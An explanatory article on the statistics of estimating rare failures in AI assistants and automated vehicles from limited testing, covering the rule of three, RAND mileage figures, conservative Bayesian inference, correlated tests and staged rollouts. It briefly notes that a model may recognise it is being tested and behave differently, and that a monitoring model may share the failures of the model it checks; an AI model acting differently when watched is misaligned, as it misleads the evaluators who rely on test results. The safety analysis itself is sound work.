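# Estimating the failure risk of AI systems deployed more widely than they can be tested

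## Why deployment finds failures that testing misses

AI developers test a system on thousands or perhaps millions of cases before they release it, but people may then use it billions of times. A failure that occurs once in several million uses will probably not appear in testing, so users will probably be the first to see it. Estimating the risk of such failures means working out how much a developer, a regulator or an outside researcher can conclude about a system's rarest and worst behaviour from far fewer cases than it will eventually handle.

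Developers of automated vehicles have faced this question the longest. Automated vehicles are road vehicles that software drives for some or all of a trip, using cameras and other sensors. Developers test them in simulated traffic, on closed tracks, and on public roads with a person ready to take over. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Their developers run them on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule), use prepared prompts to try to elicit dangerous content, and have people or other models attack them (red-teaming). Some also hold a beta test, a trial with a limited group of users.

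### Exposure, failure rate and operating conditions

Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, such as miles driven, messages answered or hours of agent work. The failure rate is the probability of a specified failure per unit of exposure. The failure needs to be specified because we learn little from adding together very different failures, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong and a chatbot explaining how to make a poison.

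A count of failures is hard to interpret without its exposure. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) contains a worked example with two air traffic control sectors. In sector BLUE, 70% of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending; in sector RED, 50% do. Asked which sector has the bigger problem with vertical movement, most workshop audiences pick BLUE. But aircraft in BLUE spend 70% of their flight time climbing or descending, and aircraft in RED only 10%. A minute of climb or descent in BLUE is therefore no riskier than a minute of level flight, while in RED it is nine times as risky. (Which sector is more dangerous overall is still open. That would take the number of incidents and the hours flown in each.)

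A system's operating conditions are the mix of situations, users and environments in which people use it. In the aviation example, they include the split between level flight and vertical movement. If RED's traffic took on BLUE's split, and each minute of each kind of flight stayed as risky as before, RED's overall incident rate would rise to about 3.7 times its old value. The change in split is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions that produced the evidence and the conditions in which people later use the system.

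Take, as a running example, a hypothetical AI assistant that answers 1 billion messages a day and fails seriously once in every 10 million. Its users run into about 100 serious failures a day. Before release its developer tested it on 1 million messages, which we can generously assume came from the same mix as real use. The expected number of failures in that test is 0.1, and the probability of seeing none is

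(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The developer therefore has a 90% chance of seeing no failures in testing. After release, the assistant handles as many messages in 90 seconds as it did in the whole test.

| Messages answered | Time this takes in service | Expected serious failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | under a tenth of a second | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 86 seconds | 0.1 | 10% |
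| 10 million | 14 minutes | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 2.4 hours | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 billion | one day | 100 | practically certain |

A test with no failures also does little to distinguish a good assistant from a bad one. An assistant with a failure rate ten times higher, and so 1,000 serious failures a day, would still get through the test without a failure 37% of the time. When a test finds no failures, statisticians therefore report an upper confidence bound on the failure rate rather than a rate of zero. The true rate would exceed this bound only if the test result were unusually lucky.

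The failure rate in this example is hypothetical, but the volume is realistic and, if anything, low. In August 2025, the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV reported OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. A year later, more than 1 billion people were using it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

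### Three reasons tests miss failures

In the running example, deployment finds failures that testing misses only because the test has too few trials. Real safety tests are often much smaller than the example's million messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for deployed models. The paper explains that this gap matters even when the test queries are a fair sample of real ones, because a test reveals the unwanted behaviour only if it appears in at least one of the test's few outputs. Deployment produces vastly more outputs, and where a single failure could be catastrophic, one bad output is enough to cause harm.

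The number of prompts in a test can overstate how thorough it is, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt on one run but comply on the next. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, notes that safety benchmarks typically run each prompt one to three times, often with the randomness setting at zero. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 100 tries, three ordinary runs will all produce refusals 97% of the time, and the model will then score the same as one that always refuses. Broadwater ran several models repeatedly on the same set of about 90 safety and security prompts and found that models with similar scores under shallow testing could have substantially different failure rates. Broadwater counted any output that was not both safe and coherent as a failure,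 including gibberish, so the finding is better evidence of how far shallow scores can mislead than of how often any of the models would hurt someone.

Tests can also be unrepresentative. Suppose all of the hypothetical assistant's serious failures come from one kind of conversation that makes up a thousandth of its traffic, such as long exchanges about medication in a language the testers do not speak. In those conversations, 1 in 10,000 messages leads to a serious failure. A test that leaves them out will find no serious failures, however large it is, while a test of only 100,000 messages, all from such conversations, would find about ten.

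Test sets can differ from real use in something as basic as language. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). An English-only test set would miss most of what those people type. Similarly, a developer who tests vehicles only in a dry, sunny city has little evidence about how they will handle ice. Even if the prompts are representative, the trials won't be if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

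Testing can overestimate the failure rate as well as underestimate it. Red-teamers look for failures, so the rate they record will normally be higher than the rate in everyday use, and a developer who applied it to everyday use would overestimate the daily count. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it is hard to forecast failures from red-teaming results without some idea of how often ordinary users do what the red-teamers did.

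The last reason is that the system or the world changes after the test. Developers update the model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. Operators install new software in a vehicle or move it to a city with different junctions. Users change too. Jones and colleagues point out that a developer can partly correct for an unrepresentative test with data from a beta test, but that this doesn't account for shifts over time.

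OpenAI's usage figures give some idea of how quickly the mix of requests changes. After the company released a new image generator in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages that involved making, analysing or finding media rose to 7.8%. Six months after signing up, users were also sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. A beta test that followed new users only through their first month would therefore have missed many of the things they went on to do. The figures cover only personal accounts and measure use, not failures, so they can't show whether the failure rate changed too. They do give reason to doubt that a sample of messages from last winter still represents this summer's traffic. Even at a constant failure rate, a user who sends 50% more messages will encounter 50% more failures on average.

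The three reasons call for different remedies. Enlarging the hypothetical developer's test from 1 million to 100 million messages would address the shortage of trials, since about ten serious failures should then appear. But if the test omits the one kind of conversation that causes them, the larger test will also show no failures, and the developer will be more falsely reassured. If the developer replaces the model the following month, even a huge and perfectly representative test describes a product that nobody uses any more, and the only remedy is to measure again.

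### Learning from samples of one or fewer

Organisations had to learn from small numbers of events long before AI. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how they do this when "history is not generous with experience", and described two ways. An organisation can study each event it has closely and from several points of view. It can also simulate experience it never had by examining near-histories (things that almost happened) and hypothetical histories (things that might have happened under different circumstances).

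Close study gets more than one observation from a single event. Flight Safety Foundation, drawing on the 1991 paper, advises airlines to treat an accident as a detailed story instead of a single data point. The story breaks down into many small events, and people with different expertise will interpret the connections between them differently. Even one accident may expose a hazard nobody had thought of, which is valuable although it has no statistical weight. Michal Tamuz, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, described two limits of studying a single accident in *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004). It may be hard to tell whether an earlier condition helped to cause the outcome or merely coincided with it, and a fight over liability can obscure the real causes.

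Near-histories, such as narrow escapes, provide more cases to learn from than accidents alone. The reasoning is that the events that occurred are draws from a wider distribution of events that could have occurred, and that an accident and a narrow escape may differ only by luck. Tamuz gives a case from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential programme through which American pilots and controllers report dangerous situations. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent wake of Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The reports revealed the hazard before it had caused a crash, but the information did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, and the rules did not change until after several accidents.

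A record of past operation can also mislead. *Dealing with Unusual Experiences* (Garud, Dunbar and Bartel, 2010) describes the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, during which video suggested that a piece of foam had struck the underside of the wing. Foam had fallen on most earlier flights without causing significant damage, and NASA, which had once treated it as a safety risk, had come to regard it as acceptable. Some engineers thought this piece looked larger than usual and wanted tests. Others argued from experience that nothing needed doing, and they prevailed. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth. NASA had counted each earlier strike as a success when it could have counted it as a warning. The record was also short and came from smaller pieces of foam, so it was poor evidence that this strike was safe.

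Hypothetical histories go further from the record, since nobody has observed any part of them, and their value depends on the model or imagination that produced them. An organisation has to agree on what its history means and get that meaning right, and March and colleagues warned that none of their methods guarantees either.

Four ways of learning more about AI systems build on these ideas or get around the shortage of history. In a staged rollout, a developer expands a system's use in steps, with a check before each one, and so gathers real history while relatively few people are at risk. Engineers can also simulate history by generating rare situations or sampling a model's outputs many times, then use the results to estimate how often failures would occur in ordinary use. Near-miss analysts count precursors, events in which some of the steps or barrier failures that lead to an accident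 occurred but the accident did not, and estimate how often the remaining steps would have followed. Incident reporting collects failures from the field, so that investigators can study each one closely and spot patterns among events that seemed isolated to each company.

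## What a record with few or no failures can show

These four methods exist because plain counting requires observing so many uses. A developer with only a count of uses and failures can still work out which failure rates are implausible given that count. The arithmetic is short, but its assumptions need more care.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, whatever happened on the other uses. The probability that it gets through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, and at some point it is so unlikely that we stop believing in that value of p. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the upper confidence bound is the p that solves

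(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n uses without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The developer in the running example saw no serious failures in 1 million messages, so it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million. At 1 billion messages a day, that bound allows up to about 3,000 serious failures a day, while the true number in the example is 100.

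"95% confident" here means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. That is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which nobody can calculate without some view of how likely the different rates were before the test.

A system that just meets the target failure rate will usually fail to demonstrate it this way. To bring the bound down to 100 failures a day, the developer needs 30 million messages without a failure, and an assistant that fails on average once in 10 million messages has only a 5% chance of passing that test. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the one the developer wants to demonstrate.

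### When some failures occur

If the test does turn up failures, the developer can use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Write μ for the expected number of failures in the test, which is p × n. The probability of seeing k failures or fewer is

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^k/k!).

Setting this equal to 0.05, solving for μ and dividing by n gives the upper bound on the failure rate. With k = 0, the equation becomes e^(−μ) = 0.05, which gives the rule of three again. With one failure, μ is 4.74, and with three failures it is 7.75.

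| Serious failures in 1 million test messages | Best estimate per day in service | 95% upper bound per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 17,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 118,000 |

A single failure raises the bound by more than half. With 100 failures, the bound is only 18% above the best estimate. The estimate becomes more precise as failures accumulate, so it takes more exposure to measure a safer system's failure rate with the same precision.

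### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

The best-known application of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock put that rate into the formula for zero failures and found that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet, then 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

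They also answered two harder questions, for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
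| The rate is 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Death counts vary by chance, so a developer has to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths to estimate the fatality rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. The mileage in the third row grows as the difference in safety between automated vehicles and human drivers shrinks. If automated vehicles were 5% safer instead of 20%, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

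Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". Their figures support this for deaths, at least before release, though a hundred cars could drive enough miles in a month to answer the simplest question about crashes. The human benchmark in the formula also changes over time and depends on who is counted. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matches today's drivers may not match drivers in ten years. It includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate, and leaving them out would lower the benchmark and raise the mileage needed. The assumed fleet size is the most dated part of the analysis. A hundred cars was larger than any known fleet in 2016, and fleets have grown a great deal since.

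An AI assistant accumulates exposure much faster than a car. To measure the hypothetical assistant's failure rate to within 20%, its developer would again need about 96 failures, which would take 960 million messages, or roughly one day of service. Before release, the developer is as short of exposure as any carmaker. After release, it has plenty of messages but is limited by how many of them people or automated systems can check.

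### The 1993 results on software

Aviation engineers had faced the same problem earlier, with much stricter targets. By about 1990, some safety-critical equipment on airliners had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Such a strict target makes sense because the risk adds up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and that each aircraft carries many such systems.

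In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a tester would have to wait for a highly reliable system to fail. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, a single failure would give a very poor estimate of the rate.

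Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate as bugs were removed. For one program, the line reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli generously assumed that the line would stay straight until it reached the target.

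As testing continues, each new bug takes longer to find and removing it improves the software less, mainly because testers find the worst bugs first. Littlewood and Strigini illustrated this with a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, its estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of operation.

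A system may be safer than these results allow anyone to demonstrate. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood began asking how Airbus's sales talk had come to present the one-in-a-billion requirement as fact for its fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers relay the pilot's commands. Strigini also observes that scheduled air travel has turned out to be remarkably safe. The aircraft may well have met the requirement, but nobody could have shown this by testing before they flew.

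The limit described in the 1993 work depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly gather. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that even friendly readers had credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. By then, cheap computing had moved the limit, because engineers could run enormous numbers of simulated tests. But once the number of tests is no longer the obstacle, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the test oracle (whatever decides if an output is correct) detects every failure.

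A developer who has a second AI model grade 30 million answers faces the same problem, because the grader may miss some failures. If it recognises only half of the serious failures and finds none in n answers, the result supports an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n. The share of failures a grader catches is hard to know when nobody has yet seen those failures.

### Why an ordinary prior settles the answer

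The calculations so far leave out anything the developer knew before the test. Bayesian inference lets an assessor include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the observed record at that rate. Rescaling the results so that they total 1 gives the posterior. The assessor can use it to find the probability that the rate is below a given figure, which the classical method could not provide.

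A clean record does little to distinguish one low failure rate from another. After 1 million messages without a failure, the assessor can all but rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, because an assistant with that rate would have had only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing. But an assistant that fails once in 100 million messages had a 99% chance of passing, and one that fails once in 10 billion had a 99.99% chance. The relative weight of those two rates is therefore almost the same in the posterior as in the prior.

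Assessors often choose their prior from the beta distributions, a family with a parameter, a. The smaller a is, the more weight the prior puts on failure rates near zero. After n uses without a failure, the expected failure rate is about a/n. In the running example, the uniform prior (a = 1), which treats every rate as equally likely, gives 1,000 expected failures a day. The Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5), a common default, gives 500, and a prior with a = 0.01 gives 10. If the test had produced 100 failures, the three estimates would have been within about 1% of each other.

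Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that people often choose such a distribution because it looks plausible or simplifies the algebra. That choice adds assumptions without evidence, which largely determine the conclusion when there are few or no failures.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of the assessor, who states only the beliefs they can defend. The assessor then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors would produce. Zhao and colleagues apply this method to the probability of a fatal event per mile.

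The assessor begins with the engineering goal, ε, which is the failure rate the developers were aiming for, and states a confidence θ that they achieved it:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ.

In the paper's main example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, so ε = 1.09 × 10^−10, and the assessor's confidence θ is 0.9. That confidence might come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely without machine learning, since engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. It also helps to know what fraction of similar systems that passed the same checks later proved sound.

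The assessor also sets a lower limit on the failure rate:

Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1.

However good the software, a tyre can still burst on a motorway. Zhao and colleagues put p_l at 10^−15.

After the cars drive n miles without a death, the assessor wants to know how confident to be that X is no higher than some required figure, p. Infinitely many priors fit the two statements above. Zhao and colleagues proved that the least favourable of them puts all its probability on two values. When there have been no deaths, those values are ε, with probability θ, and a rate just above p, with probability 1 − θ. The car therefore either only just meets the goal or only just misses the requirement, so miles without a death favour the first possibility over the second as weakly as possible.

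Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior confidence

c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n],

and solving for the mileage gives, very nearly,

n = ln[(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (p − ε).

To claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, we set c = 0.95 and p = 1.09 × 10^−8. This gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND study. The conservative method needs fewer miles here because the assessor was already 90% confident before the car set off. That confidence is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1, so the miles only need to slightly more than double the odds. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence in the goal needs 476 million miles. The two methods require the same mileage when the starting confidence, θ, is about 49%.

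The result therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify θ. Being 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a strong assumption. Zhao and colleagues think that beliefs of this form are reasonable, though not necessarily for a goal this ambitious. The prior still influences the result, but only through a few numbers that an outsider can see and dispute. The method also limits what testing can show, since no number of miles without a failure will support a claim better than ε.

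After a death, the least favourable prior may move the good case from ε down to the lower limit, p_l, because a death is least likely with a car that almost never kills anyone. With one death on record, supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior and 3.88 billion under conservative inference with θ = 0.9. The lower limit made no difference while the record was clean, but lowering it from 10^−15 to 10^−18 would now raise the requirement to about 5.6 billion miles, so an assessor would have to justify the choice of p_l.

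Which prior is cautious also depends on the quantity being calculated. The two-point prior above is the worst case for confidence in a bound, but a different prior is the worst case for the expected number of deaths. Using the two-point prior to calculate expected deaths would therefore give too low a figure.

In the running example, suppose the developer is 90% confident that the assistant fails at most once in a billion messages. After no serious failures in 1 million messages, the same formula gives a bound of about 750 serious failures a day, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. With 10% confidence, the bound is about 5,100. It is hard to see how a developer could justify 90% confidence for a frontier model. Engineers can verify a simple emergency stop, but they have no comparable way to verify a large language model, so the developer would have to rely on a simple safeguard outside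 the model, such as a hard limit on how much money an agent can spend.

### Failures that come in clusters

All of these formulas assume that the uses are independent, but messages to a chatbot often aren't. Suppose the million test messages came from 100,000 conversations of ten messages each, and that a failure spoils the whole conversation. The developer then has 100,000 independent trials instead of a million. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 3 bad conversations in every 100,000, or 3,000 a day in service. Since each could contain up to ten bad messages, the bound on bad messages rises from 3,000 a day to 30,000.

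Here the developer knows how the messages group together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers the case where the assessor only suspects that the tests are correlated. Its model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another, and lets the assessor assign a small probability to positive correlation, meaning that failures tend to cluster and so do successes.

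Even a slight suspicion that tests are correlated can greatly weaken what an assessor can conclude from a record without failures. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 21,000 uses. An assessor who thinks there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated can claim with the same confidence only that it fails less than once in ten uses.

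The worst case behind this result is a system that is certain to pass every test if it passes the first. Further clean tests can never count against that possibility, but they do slowly count against a system that is good but imperfect, since one that fails once in 100,000 uses has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row. As the clean run gets longer, the worst case becomes more probable relative to the good but imperfect system, and eventually each new success lowers the assessor's confidence.

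Perfect correlation is extreme, but it represents ordinary problems, such as test cases that were all easy or a broken oracle that misses every failure. A few failures can therefore help, because they show that the tests can produce failures and that the oracle can detect them. Developers can check the oracle without waiting for real failures by planting known ones and seeing whether it detects them. For very simple software, such as the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, the assessor may also assign some probability to the software having no faults, and then a long run without failures never lowers confidence. Salako and Zhao don't extend this to automated vehicles, whose machine-learning software nobody can expect to be free of faults.

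AI agents make the problem harder because each step in a task depends on the steps before it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating bounds from records of such dependent steps as an open problem.

### Many copies of one system

As Butler and Finelli point out, software has its faults from the start, and it fails when an input reaches one of them, not because it wears out. A thousand cars with the same software therefore have the same software faults, and so do all the copies of an AI model that answer users at the same moment. Running many copies collects exposure quickly, but a change in the world that triggers a fault may trigger it in every copy at once.

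Suppose the hypothetical assistant's serious failures all come from an event that happens on average one day a year, such as the spread of a new trick for getting past its safeguards, and that each such day brings 36,500 failures. The average is still 100 a day, but there is a 92% chance that the assistant's first 30 days pass without such an event. Its developer would then have a record of 30 billion messages with no serious failures. Applying the rule of three to messages would give an upper bound of one failure every ten days, a thousandth of the true average rate. The rule assumes independent trials, which here are days rather than messages, and 30 days without a failure can't rule out such events happening as often as once every ten or eleven days.

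A second system that checks the first may not solve this. If each failed on one use in 10,000, and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 100 million uses. Engineers have long hoped to get very high reliability this way, by combining versions of a program written by separate teams. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't simply assume the versions fail independently, and that experiments can't establish this at the failure rates that matter, because that would take as much testing as the original problem. The same objection applies to one language model monitoring another, perhaps more strongly if they share training data.

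### Starting the count again after an update

Every calculation above applies to one version of a system. In principle, an update sets the count back to zero, even if it only repairs a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

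Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence from an old version an assessor can apply to a new one. The assessor adds one more belief, a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same mathematics applies to a car that moves to a new city. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the 95% claim with θ = 0.9. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further miles. At 99%, it needs about 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version drove.

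Discarding the old record and starting afresh would not reduce the requirement for the new version to 69 million miles. That figure relied on direct grounds for 90% confidence in the old version's design, and for the new version the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. Past a certain point, extra failure-free miles with the old version increase the miles the new version needs, because a very long clean record fits best with an exceptionally safe old version, and the least favourable prior pairs such a version with a worse successor. Zhao and colleagues also reject inferring safety from a falling rate of takeovers by human drivers.

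When the count restarts, an AI assistant in service can rebuild it much faster for some operating conditions than for others. At 1 billion messages a day, the hypothetical assistant handles 30 million messages in 43 minutes. If dangerous conversations make up only a thousandth of its traffic, handling 30 million messages of that kind takes 30 days. A developer who updates the model every month would barely complete the count before having to restart it.

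### When the log leaves out the kind of failure

Real logs often record that something went wrong but not what. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined whether an assessor can make up for missing detail by being cautious. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows an automated vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. A coarse log counts both as failures without distinguishing them.

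The missing detail makes no difference until the first failure, but after that it can make an enormous difference. In one example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor meets a very demanding accuracy target, and the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first mistake. An assessor who knows which kind of mistake it was, and has grounds to set a minimum rate for each kind, needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence. An assessor whose log doesn't record the kind of mistake needs about a thousandth of that. If the better-informed assessor can set a minimum only for the combined rate of the two kinds, no number of correct decisions will be enough.

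Knowing more makes the assessor less confident because the least favourable prior includes the possibility that a good monitor practically never makes one of the two kinds of mistake. If that kind occurs, it is strong evidence that the monitor isn't a good one. With the coarse log, the assessor can't draw that inference, so a calculation that looks cautious is too optimistic. Both figures are worst cases, not forecasts of how the monitor will perform.

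If an assessor has only the coarse log, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible split of the failures between the two kinds and reporting the lowest confidence. Recording the kind of each failure from the start is better, but it can take a lot of work. Once a car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had carried on, so an analyst has to reconstruct it, usually with a simulation.

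An AI assistant's safety filter can block a harmless request or let a dangerous one through. If a log counts both simply as errors, developers can't tell from it how many of each occurred. Broadwater's count similarly combines incoherent and unsafe answers.

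## Raising exposure in stages

In a staged rollout, a developer first releases the new system to a small share of users or in a few places, and collects the exposure it couldn't get before release. This evidence comes from real use, so it doesn't depend on guesses about how people will behave, but any failures also have real consequences.

### The rules of a rollout

The developer has to choose how much exposure to allow at first, which signals to watch, what result permits the next step, and what result stops or reverses the rollout. It helps to make these choices before starting, because once a release is under way, people who want it to succeed will find reasons to discount a bad signal.

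Software companies can automate most of the procedure. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system that releases a new feature to a small proportion of users and monitors key performance metrics as data arrive. If a metric gets worse, the system stops the rollout and alerts the feature's developer. A separate algorithm determines when to widen access and by how much.

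The monitoring uses a variant of the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses each time new data come in. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical assistant gives a new version 1% of its traffic and wants to know whether it fails twice as often as the old one. At the old rate, that share of traffic produces one serious failure a day, and at the doubled rate it produces two. After t days and k failures, the data favour the doubled rate by a factor of

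2^k × e^(−t).

Each failure doubles the factor, and each day divides it by about 2.7. A developer who accepts roughly a 5% risk of each kind of mistake stops the rollout when the factor rises above 19 and widens it when the factor falls below 1/19. In this example the test takes a little over a week on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Testing the failure count every morning at an ordinary 5% threshold would cause more false alarms, because each check adds another chance of crossing the threshold by luck.

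The test is much faster when it uses signals that many users generate, such as error messages or abandoned conversations. When it tracks serious failures, most of the time is spent waiting for one to occur.

### How long a stage takes to catch a failure

At full scale the hypothetical assistant has 100 serious failures a day. If a stage receives a share s of the traffic, and monitoring catches a share d of the failures, the developer will catch 100 × s × d failures a day on average. The chance of catching at least one within t days is

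1 − e^(−100 × s × d × t),

which reaches 95% when the exponent is about −3, and so

t ≈ 3 / (100 × s × d).

With 1% of traffic and perfect monitoring, that takes three days. If monitoring catches only a fifth of failures, it takes 15.

| Share of traffic | Serious failures a day | Time for a 95% chance of catching one, if monitoring catches all | The same, if it catches a fifth | Failures during a two-day response |
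|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 30 days | 150 days | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 3 days | 15 days | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 hours | 1.5 days | 20 |
| 100% | 100 | 43 minutes | 3.6 hours | 200 |

A smaller first stage doesn't reduce the number of failures that happen before the developer catches one. If monitoring catches one failure in five, the first one caught will be the fifth on average, whether the first five take five days at 1% of traffic or just over an hour at full scale. Reducing that number requires better monitoring. A smaller stage limits the failures that happen afterwards, while somebody reads the report, decides that it matters and withdraws the new version. If this takes two days, another 200 people will encounter a serious failure at full scale, compared with two at 1%. The developer can therefore choose the first share of traffic based on how long a response would take and how many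 failures would be tolerable in the meantime.

A stage can also reveal a bad version much sooner than it can confirm a good one. If an update made the assistant fail ten times as often, a 1% stage with perfect monitoring would have a 95% chance of showing a failure within about seven hours. But by the rule of three, three days without a failure at 1% only support the claim that the assistant has no more than about 100 serious failures a day at full scale.

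### Failures that a small stage misses

Some harms take a long time to show. A user may follow bad advice about medication for weeks before falling ill, or a company may install code with a security hole that nobody exploits until the following year. Suppose each of the assistant's serious failures becomes visible 60 days after the conversation. The developer runs it at 1% of traffic for 15 days and at 10% for another 15, sees nothing wrong, and releases it to everyone. By day 60, about 3,165 failures will have happened, and the first will only just be becoming visible. Holding the assistant at 1% for all 60 days would have reduced the number to 60. To catch a harm, a stage therefore has to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear, which is hard to arrange when the developer replaces the product every few months.

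A 15-day stage will also probably miss any failures that an outside event triggers about once a year, however many users it includes.

Other failures occur only at large scale. A thousand robotaxis that lose their data connection and stop in the road together could block a city's ambulances, though one would be only a nuisance. An assistant that wrongly tells millions of people on the same morning that their bank is about to fail could start a run on the bank. The same answer to a few customers would have little effect. The formula above assumes that the failure rate stays the same as exposure grows. That assumption is wrong for failures that depend on how many copies are running, so a clean record at 1% exposure gives no upper bound on the risk at 100%.

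### Confidence bootstrapping

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a mathematical method for deciding how much larger the next stage can be after one ends without a failure. The method, called confidence bootstrapping, estimates how likely the system is to get through a limited next period without a mishap, because nobody can show early on that its failure rate is low enough for its whole life. If that probability is high enough, the operator can go ahead, and completing the period safely then supports a longer one.

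The assessor begins with a confidence P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Otherwise, with probability 1 − P, it fails on each use with some unknown probability q. After n uses without a mishap, the probability that the system will get through m more is

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

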